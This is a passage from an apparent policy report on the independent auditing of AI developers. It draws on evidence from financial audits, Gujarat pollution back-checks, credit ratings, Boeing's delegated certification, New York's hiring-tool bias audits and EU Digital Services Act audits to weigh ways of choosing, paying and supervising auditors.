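Defenders of AI auditing can reply that financial auditing also started without settled standards. When the laws of 1933 and 1934 made audits compulsory, American auditors had no agreed list of procedures. In 1938 the drug company McKesson & Robbins turned out to have invented about $19 million of its assets, much of it stock in warehouses that didn't exist. Its auditor, Price Waterhouse, had not visited the warehouses, because custom didn't require it. The following year the profession adopted its first formal auditing procedures, which included observing the stock and asking customers directly what they owed.

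The history of financial auditing suggests that AI audits need not wait for perfect criteria. McKesson & Robbins's auditors could have done useful work in 1937 by inspecting a warehouse, and an AI auditor can already check a developer's records. Brundage and colleagues expect standards to improve as auditors learn from real-world outcomes. But accountants learned from frauds that were visible, countable and survivable. AI auditors would have to learn mostly from near misses and from audits repeated by a second auditor. Both require developers and auditors to disclose failures that have not yet hurt anyone.

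The history also suggests that someone other than auditors should write the standards. American accountants set their own auditing rules for more than sixty years after McKesson & Robbins, and Congress took that role away from them only after Enron collapsed.

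## Evidence from pollution audits, rating agencies and safety certification

Researchers usually infer financial auditors' honesty from indirect signs, such as how often they issue warnings, because the true state of a client's accounts is hard to observe. Pollution audits are easier to check because someone with the right equipment can remeasure the same chimney a few days after the auditor. Economists did this in Gujarat, India, in an experiment that provides the strongest evidence that auditors report differently when the companies they audit no longer choose and pay them.

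### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired and paid a certified audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor that filed false reports.

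Hardly anyone trusted the audit reports. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in their study, cost about 40,000. Auditors and factories told them that a factory could buy a report for 10,000 rupees, or about $200. At these prices, many auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

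Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the factories for the new system and left the rest under the old one. For those in the new system, four things changed during 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
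- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the factory and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year only, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

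Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for particulates from their boilers, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors seem to have made up numbers just below the limit, which would attract little attention. The table gives the share of particulate readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

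| | Auditors' readings | Colleges' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one. The new system therefore changed how auditors behaved, and didn't just attract more honest ones.

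Factories also responded to the new system by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. (A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary.) This result is less certain than the one on false reports, because it depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

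The dirtiest factories made almost all of the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme cases. It threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was under one and a half times the limit. Honest reports reduced pollution where they were likely to lead to serious punishment. An honest audit of an AI developer might change very little if no regulator would act on a bad result.

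### Why nobody can credit a single reform

The researchers introduced the reforms as a package because they had too few factories to test each one separately. They also expected the reforms to depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. Back-checks would be weak if factories still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would bring in work. Random assignment would do little good if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

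Two findings hint at the separate effects. When accuracy pay began, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. But accuracy pay began for everyone in the new system at once, so another change that year could explain part of the rise. Auditors also became more accurate at factories under the old system after a college had recently checked their work, perhaps because they realised that someone might check them there too.

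Anyone who proposes only one of these reforms for AI, such as paying auditors from a common fund, therefore can't cite the 80% reduction as evidence for it. Gujarat adopted most of the package in January 2015. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, the regulator now assigns auditors at random, sets their fees in advance and has academic experts recheck their work. *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, an announcement by J-PAL, a network of economists who run randomised trials, describes the changes as part of what the researchers had tested. Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might start to collude with auditors over a longer period, so the permanent system may work less well than the experiment did.

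Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of about $7,300, although they say these figures are far from definitive.

### Who pays for a credit rating

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. It involves more judgement than a pollution reading, so it is closer to what an auditor of AI safety would have to provide.

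The rating agencies Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) both used to charge investors for their ratings. Jiang and colleagues explain that Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970, and S&P did the same in 1974. Between those dates, the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment systems, so researchers could use Moody's as a benchmark for how S&P's ratings changed when it switched.

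Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, found that S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's when investors paid S&P. After S&P began charging bond issuers instead, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. They rose only for bonds that gave S&P a stronger conflict of interest, either because it could expect higher fees or because the issuer was less creditworthy. A general change in S&P's methods wouldn't easily explain this pattern.

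But Jiang and colleagues measured whether ratings rose, not whether they became less accurate, and S&P might have been too harsh before 1974. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) compares ratings with actual defaults and concludes that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely than agencies paid by investors. It interprets the higher ratings as better informed. One possible reason is that companies tell more to an agency they have hired. If so, an assessor on good terms with an AI developer may likewise learn more about its models, but may also be less willing to criticise them.

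Both findings could be true, since ratings might become more accurate overall while still favouring the most valuable clients. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that supports the worry about favouritism. The study compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was larger when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

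Investors also have an interest in the rating, however, because those who already own a bond want it rated highly. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that ratings tend to favour the positions of the investors who pay for them, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors. If insurers or large customers paid for AI audits, auditors would have less reason to please developers but a new reason to please the insurers or customers.

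### Auditors of factories that supply global brands

Many large companies require their suppliers to follow codes of conduct on child labour, wages, working hours and safety, and hire "social auditors" to check. These audits can fail badly. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan weeks after auditors certified its working conditions. Locked exits and barred windows trapped some of them.

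In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories, such as their industry, could not explain the results.

Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit. They recorded 8% fewer when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand paid. They also recorded 4% fewer when at least one member of the audit team had audited the factory before. The 4% figure is adjusted for factories' tendency to have fewer violations with each successive audit.

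Training in how to audit seemed to help. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses recorded about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. Auditors with more years at the company also recorded more violations, though each extra year added less. But having a team member with a graduate degree made no clear difference. For AI, this mildly supports teaching technical experts how to audit instead of assuming that their expertise is enough.

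Nobody re-inspected these factories, so Short and colleagues couldn't tell how many violations the auditors had missed. A team that records more violations may be more thorough or just fussier. The study also wasn't randomised. The brands usually decided who would pay for an audit. The auditing company's staff said this decision didn't depend on a factory's record, but some other difference could still explain part of the effect.

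An 8% difference is much smaller than the change in Gujarat. This may be because the brands usually controlled the audits even when the factories paid for them, so auditors had less reason to hope that a lenient report would bring in more work. If so, the power to choose an auditor may matter more than who pays the fee. But the two studies measured different things in very different settings, so comparing them can't establish this.

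### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

In the United States, a company can't sell a new aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. The FAA has limited staff, so the law allows it to delegate some certification work to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, these "authorised representatives" acted on the FAA's behalf while remaining Boeing employees.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, new flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months, and their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed both Boeing's design and the FAA's oversight.

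Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives in 2016, when certification of the aircraft was at its busiest. Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived "undue pressure" and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions, so it can't show how often pressure changed a decision.

The committee also documented four cases in which important information did not reach the FAA:

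- In 2013, a representative agreed to a plan to avoid presenting MCAS as a new function. Boeing was afraid that doing so would mean more certification work and more training for pilots.
- Four representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator. The pilot considered this catastrophic, and federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA.
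- In 2016, a representative asked colleagues whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, and what would happen if it received faulty sensor data. Both of these things happened in the crashes. Boeing didn't properly address the concerns, and the representative didn't take them to the FAA.
- Another representative knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft with a sensor warning that didn't work, and took no action to inform the FAA.

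Some of these representatives knew about the problem, and one tried to raise it inside Boeing. But the committee found that representatives often had no duty to tell the FAA about such problems, and not all of the four cases broke the FAA's rules. If a government let AI developers' employees certify models on its behalf, it would need to require them to report safety concerns directly to the regulator and protect them when they did.

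An earlier attempt to deal with the conflict had not been enough. FAA investigations had found that Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency were representing Boeing instead. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing agreed that the two most senior people in the programme would not advocate for the company. The survey that found widespread pressure came out in November 2016. The problem wasn't limited to Boeing. The Senate Commerce Committee heard from a whistleblower, Kucera, who had to both prepare General Electric engines for tests and conduct the tests on the FAA's behalf.

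Replacing company employees with government staff might not have solved the problem. FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own technical experts. In a 2020 draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much and 49% believed safety concerns would not be addressed.

The Boeing case is good evidence of how delegated certification can fail, but weak evidence of how often it fails, because the committee began with a disaster and examined only one manufacturer's programme. The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers' employees for decades, and flying became much safer during that time. A fair test would compare delegated certification with certification by the FAA's own staff, which the committee did not attempt.

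### What a second auditor could check at an AI company

The Gujarat back-checks worked because the colleges measured the same pollutants at the same place with the same methods, and compared them with a legal limit. Some parts of an AI audit could be checked in a similar way. A second auditor could rerun a biology test, count how many releases lack a test result, or look up who had access to a model on a given day. In one respect this would be easier than checking pollution, because a factory's emissions change from day to day, while a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the first auditor tested.

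The second auditor would have to follow the same procedure as the first. The format of a virology test can change a model's score considerably, as it did for OpenAI's o3, so a second auditor who used a different format might accuse an honest auditor of inflating the result. Raji and colleagues found that nearly all the audit systems they surveyed had specific standards that helped define what the auditor should examine. AI auditors would need similarly precise rules before anyone could fairly punish them when a second audit produced a different result.

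A judgement such as "this model adds very little to the risk of a catastrophe" is much harder to check. Two competent auditors could study the same evidence and disagree, and there may be no measurement that would settle who was right. Waiting to see what happens wouldn't help much either. Suppose a lenient auditor estimates the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1% a year for each of five developers, when the true risk is 1% each. If the risks were independent, there would still be about a 60% chance of no catastrophe in ten years, in which case the auditor's record would look perfect although its estimates were ten times too low.

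Like AI auditors, rating agencies make predictions, but they rate many bonds and some borrowers default, so researchers can eventually compare the ratings with what happened. In Gujarat, auditors filed more than 13,000 pollution readings in two years, which made a consistent bias easy to detect. An AI auditor might give only a few overall judgements about risk each year, so bias would be harder to detect.

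Paying for accuracy would be difficult for the same reason. A regulator could reward AI auditors whose judgements matched those of a second auditor, but each auditor would then have a reason to guess what the other would say. An auditor who noticed a danger that everyone else had missed could lose money by reporting it. Bonuses for the easily measured parts of an audit could also draw effort away from more important parts.

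There are also far fewer organisations able to assess a frontier model than there were pollution auditors in Gujarat. Forty-two audit firms took part in the first year of the experiment there, and more auditors wanted to join the new system than it could use. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year when an auditor needs a lot of time to learn about a client. Longer assignments would suit AI audits, although they would also give the auditor and the developer's staff more time to become friendly.

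These differences make it unwise to predict a specific percentage improvement from similar reforms in AI. Gujarat's auditors fabricated simple measurements, and there is no evidence that assessors of frontier models do anything similar. The more likely problem is an auditor who leaves out a worrying test result or accepts a weak argument without comment. A back-checker could catch some of this by comparing the first auditor's working files with its report, even without knowing the true level of risk.

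## What mandatory audits of algorithms have produced

New York City and the European Union already require companies to have algorithms audited. The city's law covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire, and the EU's covers the largest online platforms and search engines. Under both laws, the company hires its own auditor and few settled standards exist. Many of the audits proposed for frontier developers would share these features, though neither law is about catastrophic risk.

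### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 passed in 2021 and took effect in July 2023. An employer in the city may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer hires the auditor, posts a summary of the results on its website and tells applicants that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

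The auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races by calculating an impact ratio for each group. This is the group's selection rate, meaning the share of its members that the tool selects, divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

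American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, although this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.3 could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might be breaking others. The law is meant to work through publicity, by leading applicants to avoid employers with biased tools and employers to buy fairer ones.

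### Audits that nobody could find

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. Only 18 of the employers had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit report. Most of the employers sampled hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to other kinds of work.

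Wright and colleagues couldn't say how many of the other employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it. A tool meets the second test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

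In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) attribute the law's narrow scope partly to lobbying. They interviewed 17 auditors and other experts and read the public comments on the draft rules. Civil society groups often asked the city to remove the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to exempt themselves. Industry groups wanted to keep it, and the city did. CDT also says the law was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A law on frontier AI would have the same weakness if developers could decide which of their models were dangerous enough to need an audit.

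Employers also have a reason to hide a bad result. A published ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue for discrimination under federal law, and Wright and colleagues point out that this could cost far more than the city's penalties for breaking its law, which they put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. Some auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Of the 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8, yet auditors told the interviewers that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would fall short. This is what we would expect if employers published only good results, though it doesn't prove that they did.

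### What the published audits contain

By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. In 53% of these audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier count of nine in 386, because an audit may contain dozens of ratios and is included in the 53% if even one of them is below 0.8.

A more serious problem is that 83% of the audits lacked information on the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.9. If the tool also rejected 20 women whose sex the employer didn't record, the true selection rate for women would be 45 out of 120, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios they could check in this way might be below 0.8 if everyone with missing data belonged to the group being checked, which is unlikely.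 If these people had the same mix of backgrounds as the other applicants, the figure would be 28%.

The rules also let auditors use artificial "test data" if there isn't enough real data, and 16% of the reports did so. In some cases the auditor invented applicants and gave them random scores, so the results don't measure how the tool treats real people. Employers that use the same tool may also pool their data, so an employer can post an audit with little or no information about its own hiring.

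The rules left many of these choices open. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that auditors had to work out for themselves how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no data on applicants' sex and assumed that half were women. Auditors often needed data from the company that made the software, but the law placed no duties on that company, and non-disclosure agreements hindered some auditors.

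New York's rules bar auditors from having a financial stake in the employer or the tool, but auditors disagreed about what else independence required. Some thought they could both advise and audit a client, while others refused to give any advice. Two interviewees said that advisory work paid better than audits. Some employers had another department of the same company do the audit, arguing that it was independent of the hiring team. After Enron, Congress banned financial auditors from providing several other services to companies they audit, but New York's rules largely left such decisions to auditors and their clients.

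### How New York enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025 and called it ineffective. City officials had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary. The city relied mainly on complaints from the public, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

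The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including better reviews of bias audits. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits.) An applicant rarely knows that a tool rejected them, let alone whether the employer should have had it audited, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers are obeying the law.

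The law had some effect despite little enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using the tools altogether. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it still used them, but not for jobs in New York. It is unclear whether this reduced discrimination, because nobody has to publish the same figures for human recruiters.

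### Europe's annual audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must handle complaints properly, explain how they recommend content, and assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or to children. Under Article 37, an outside auditor must check every year whether they comply with these and other duties. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann note in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) that the auditor must reach "a reasonable level of assurance", the higher of the two levels that accountants use.

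The rules on independence are much more detailed than New York's. An auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Its fee can't depend on the result, but the platform still chooses and pays the auditor.

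For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", as Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) explains. If the opinion isn't "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then publishes a reply, such as Google's report, and must give its reasons if it rejects a recommendation. The public can therefore read both the finding and the company's answer, which isn't possible for most outside assessments of frontier developers.

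Three of the four largest accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits under the Digital Services Act, which platforms published in late 2024. Every company except Wikipedia's operator received a negative overall opinion, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*. In the second round, a year later, 19 platforms received negative overall opinions, Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and only the pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive one, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

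A platform could receive a negative overall opinion for failing only some of its duties, and most opinions on individual duties were favourable. KPMG's *2024 DSA Audit Reports Benchmark* (2026) reports that the share of positive opinions rose from 72% in the first round to 79% in the second, while the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG is one of the auditors. Its percentages add up to 100, so they seem to leave out the duties on which auditors declined to give an opinion. If so, the results would appear to improve when an auditor replaced a negative opinion with no opinion.

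Auditors sometimes criticised the companies that paid them, but they were much less willing to do so on systemic risks. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that only X, formerly Twitter, received any negative opinion on its duties to assess and reduce these risks.

### Vague duties and cautious auditors

The Act requires platforms to identify and reduce systemic risks but sets no benchmark for how well they must do it. According to Albert, auditors mostly responded by checking procedures, such as whether a platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a measure against it. For example, platforms must carry out a new assessment before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. At least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do so.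 None of the three said that a particular launch should have had an assessment. That judgment would have required them to decide what counted as critical.

Auditors also took definitions from the companies they were auditing. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) found that EY, when auditing Facebook, copied the text of the law as its criteria and added "management's definition" where the text was vague. EY had agreed in its contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, not to give opinions on legal interpretation. One rule requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post obviously illegal content. Facebook's threshold was seven violations in a year, after which it would block the user in the relevant country for 24 hours. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient, but he found no case where EY challenged one of Meta's definitions.

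The EU's detailed rules may have encouraged this, because they require auditors to base their criteria on information from the platform, including its own benchmarks. Holznagel thinks this requirement should apply only to how auditors measure performance, since otherwise they are checking whether a company complies with its own reading of the law. An auditor of a frontier developer would be in a similar position if it accepted the developer's own definition of adequate safeguards.

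This approach can miss problems that ordinary users notice. Large platforms must offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user. Campaign groups complained that this option didn't stay switched on in Facebook and Instagram, but EY's audits didn't mention the problem. EY had never said that the law required users to have an effective choice, so it had no criterion for testing whether they had one.

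Vague duties also make auditors' opinions hard to compare. *DSA Audits*, a DSA Observatory post on influencer marketing, looks at how auditors of eight platforms checked that users could label commercial content. All eight passed, though their auditors seemed to understand the duty differently and checked it with varying rigour. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found similar inconsistencies in how auditors checked targeted advertising and recommendations.

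Solarova and colleagues think part of the problem is that auditors used methods designed for company accounts. Inspecting documents and interviewing managers can establish that a control exists, but a recommendation algorithm responds to each user and keeps changing. They also cite research in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to test accounts by saying that the user had commented on similar videos, although those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who relied on TikTok's explanations would have been misled, so Solarova and colleagues want auditors to simulate users and record what the algorithm shows those users.

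EY inspected some of YouTube's code and documentation, but its report expressly gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), a study of the audits of 19 platforms and search engines, also found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices, which are simpler to audit than algorithms.

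Auditors can reasonably respond that if the law doesn't say how much risk is too much, an auditor who picks a threshold is in effect making law, and different auditors would pick different ones. Solarova and colleagues accept that very rigid standards could also fail to keep up with changing algorithms. Holznagel replies that disagreement between auditors is useful because it helps regulators and the public work out what the law should mean. That seems right as long as auditors explain their reasoning and a regulator eventually settles the question. Otherwise, the disagreement only makes it easier for companies to shop for a lenient auditor.

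### X changes its auditor

Auditors were especially cautious where the European Commission, which enforces these duties, was already investigating a platform. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions in its audit of Facebook, and KPMG skipped six in its audit of TikTok, so the public got no independent opinion on the matters that most concerned the Commission. The auditors argued that the Commission might hold important evidence they hadn't seen. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had recommended this approach. Albert suspects the auditors also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

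X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave opinions anyway. It found that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommendations, content moderation, advertising and use of data contributed to systemic risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from data but didn't give it to the auditor. X's policy was to leave borderline posts up but show them to fewer people, and FTI criticised X for treating this purely as a safeguard when it could also create risks.

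X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation and the chance that the Commission would interpret the law differently. For the second round, X hired BDO, an accounting firm in the same industry group as FTI's more cautious competitors. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

X's switch looks like auditor shopping, though X may have had other reasons, and the law allows a platform to change auditors. It is also only one case, and of the 19 platforms with two rounds of reports, only AliExpress also changed auditors. But the other platforms had less reason to switch, since no other auditor had given a negative opinion on systemic risks. The Act's limits on consulting and long relationships are meant to keep auditors from getting too close to a platform, but they don't stop a platform from replacing its auditor, as X did.

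### What regulators have done with the audits

Defenders of these laws can argue that it is too early to judge them. One auditor in New York compared Local Law 144 to the first pancake, which usually turns out badly but makes the later ones possible. Another said the audits had got clients to think about responsible uses of AI, and some clients that had been reluctant to share data gave full access once early results pointed to a problem. Even a weak audit can put useful facts on record. Regulators and campaigners now know, for example, how Facebook defines "frequently" and can argue that the definition should be stricter.

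Regulators have made some use of this record. The Commission and national regulators spent a year reviewing the first audits and the platforms' own risk assessments to identify the most prominent and recurring risks, according to Scott (2025) in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*. Cases where a regulator punished a platform because of an audit are harder to find. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for breaches of transparency rules that it had been investigating since 2023. Albert says the Commission's fines rest on its own legal findings. The audits may have provided useful background, but the case doesn't show that they led to the fine.

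The best example of an official body using published audits comes from New York, where the Comptroller used them to check the regulator's work. The city had reviewed 32 companies, taken from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled by searching for posted audits. The Comptroller's staff read the same audits and showed how much the city had missed. But all 32 companies had published something, so the city was looking for violations among the employers that had done the most to comply, and those that had posted nothing faced little risk of being caught.

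Audit reports are also useful only if they remain available. New York has no public register of bias audits, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for them. They found 25 reports from 2023 but could identify 2024 successors for only 13, and some employers or auditors had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. The researchers recommend that employers submit every audit to the regulator, which would keep them all on a public website.

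Auditors' methods won't necessarily improve with practice unless a regulator tells them what was wrong with the last round of audits. By the end of 2025, the Commission still hadn't said whether auditors may withhold opinions on duties that it is investigating. EY, KPMG and BDO therefore had little reason to stop withholding them, and a platform under investigation had good reason to prefer an auditor that did so.

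## Ways to choose, pay and supervise auditors

European law lets platforms choose their own auditors, so X could drop the one that criticised it. People who want better audits of AI developers have proposed many ways to weaken this power, each dealing with a different part of the problem.

The earlier calculation makes these arrangements easier to compare. The auditor reports a finding if the chance of exposure times the loss from it (*p* × *L*) is greater than the chance of dismissal for honesty times the value of the client (*q* × *V*). The original figures were 10% × $30 million and 50% × $10 million. The table changes one number at a time, and all the figures are invented.

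| Remedy | What changes | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of concealing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $5.0 million | $3.0 million | Conceals |
| Disclosure of conflicts | Nothing | $5.0 million | $3.0 million | Conceals |
| Pooled funding, but the developer still chooses | Nothing | $5.0 million | $3.0 million | Conceals |
| Random assignment | *q* falls to 0% | $0 | $3.0 million | Reports |
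| Back-checks | *p* rises to 28% | $5.0 million | $8.4 million | Reports |
| A licence the auditor could lose | *L* rises to $60 million | $5.0 million | $6.0 million | Reports |
| Public ratings that bring in other work | *V* falls to $5 million | $2.5 million | $3.0 million | Reports |

### Disclosure and cooling-off periods

Brundage and colleagues suggest public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. A reader who learns that a developer provides 40% of an auditor's income can take a favourable report less seriously, but still can't tell what the auditor left out. Disclosure is also less useful if every qualified auditor has a similar conflict of interest.

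It works better alongside rules that forbid the worst conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the developer they audit, and would require other team members only to disclose theirs. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests making staff sell such shares, keeping recent industry employees off an auditing body's board, and capping the proportion of staff who come from the industry.

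Cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and developers make individual researchers less likely to favour a future employer, but the auditing firm still wants to keep its client. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees of a developer work on audits as subcontractors with a narrow technical task, so that cooling-off periods don't exclude too many experts. They acknowledge that the lead auditor could then be in charge in name only, while a subcontractor does all the real work. Making lead auditors sign their findings is a partial safeguard, and has improved results in financial auditing.

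### Licences and ratings

Under a licensing system, a government decides who may audit. This keeps out firms that lack the necessary skills, and an auditor that conceals a finding may lose its whole business. But the threat has to be believable. The table assumes that losing the licence would cost the auditor an extra $30 million. If the auditor thinks there is only a one in three chance that the regulator would revoke the licence, the extra expected loss is $10 million and concealment costs $4 million, which is too little to deter the auditor.

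Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with a basic tier and extra qualifications in subjects such as biosecurity. Experts without accreditation could still do limited technical work. But a developer could choose the most lenient of the accredited auditors, so accreditation reduces auditor shopping only if the minimum standard is high.

Public ratings of auditors would make leniency easier to see. A developer that picked a badly rated auditor would have to explain why, and a well-rated auditor would have less to fear from losing a customer because it could find others more easily. Deciding what to rate is difficult, because someone who reads an auditor's published review can spot a weak argument but not a missing test result. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This would expose an unusually lenient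 auditor but might also penalise one who noticed something the others had missed.

Ratings don't need legislation. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund them now, with public reports at least every quarter, though they expect the pressure from ratings to work only up to a point. If developers provided much of the money, the raters would have the same conflict of interest as the auditors.

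### Assigning auditors and pooling their fees

Random assignment does the most to remove the threat of dismissal. The developer can't choose its auditor or replace one that criticises it, so in the calculation the auditor loses no money by reporting honestly. But the developer may still be able to punish the auditor by delaying its access to models or giving it poor information. If this threat had the same effect on the auditor as a 40% chance of dismissal, reporting would cost it $4 million and it would conceal the finding. The law would therefore have to guarantee access as well. Random assignment also doesn't stop individual researchers from hoping for a job at the developer, and a simple lottery gives careless auditors as much work as careful ones.

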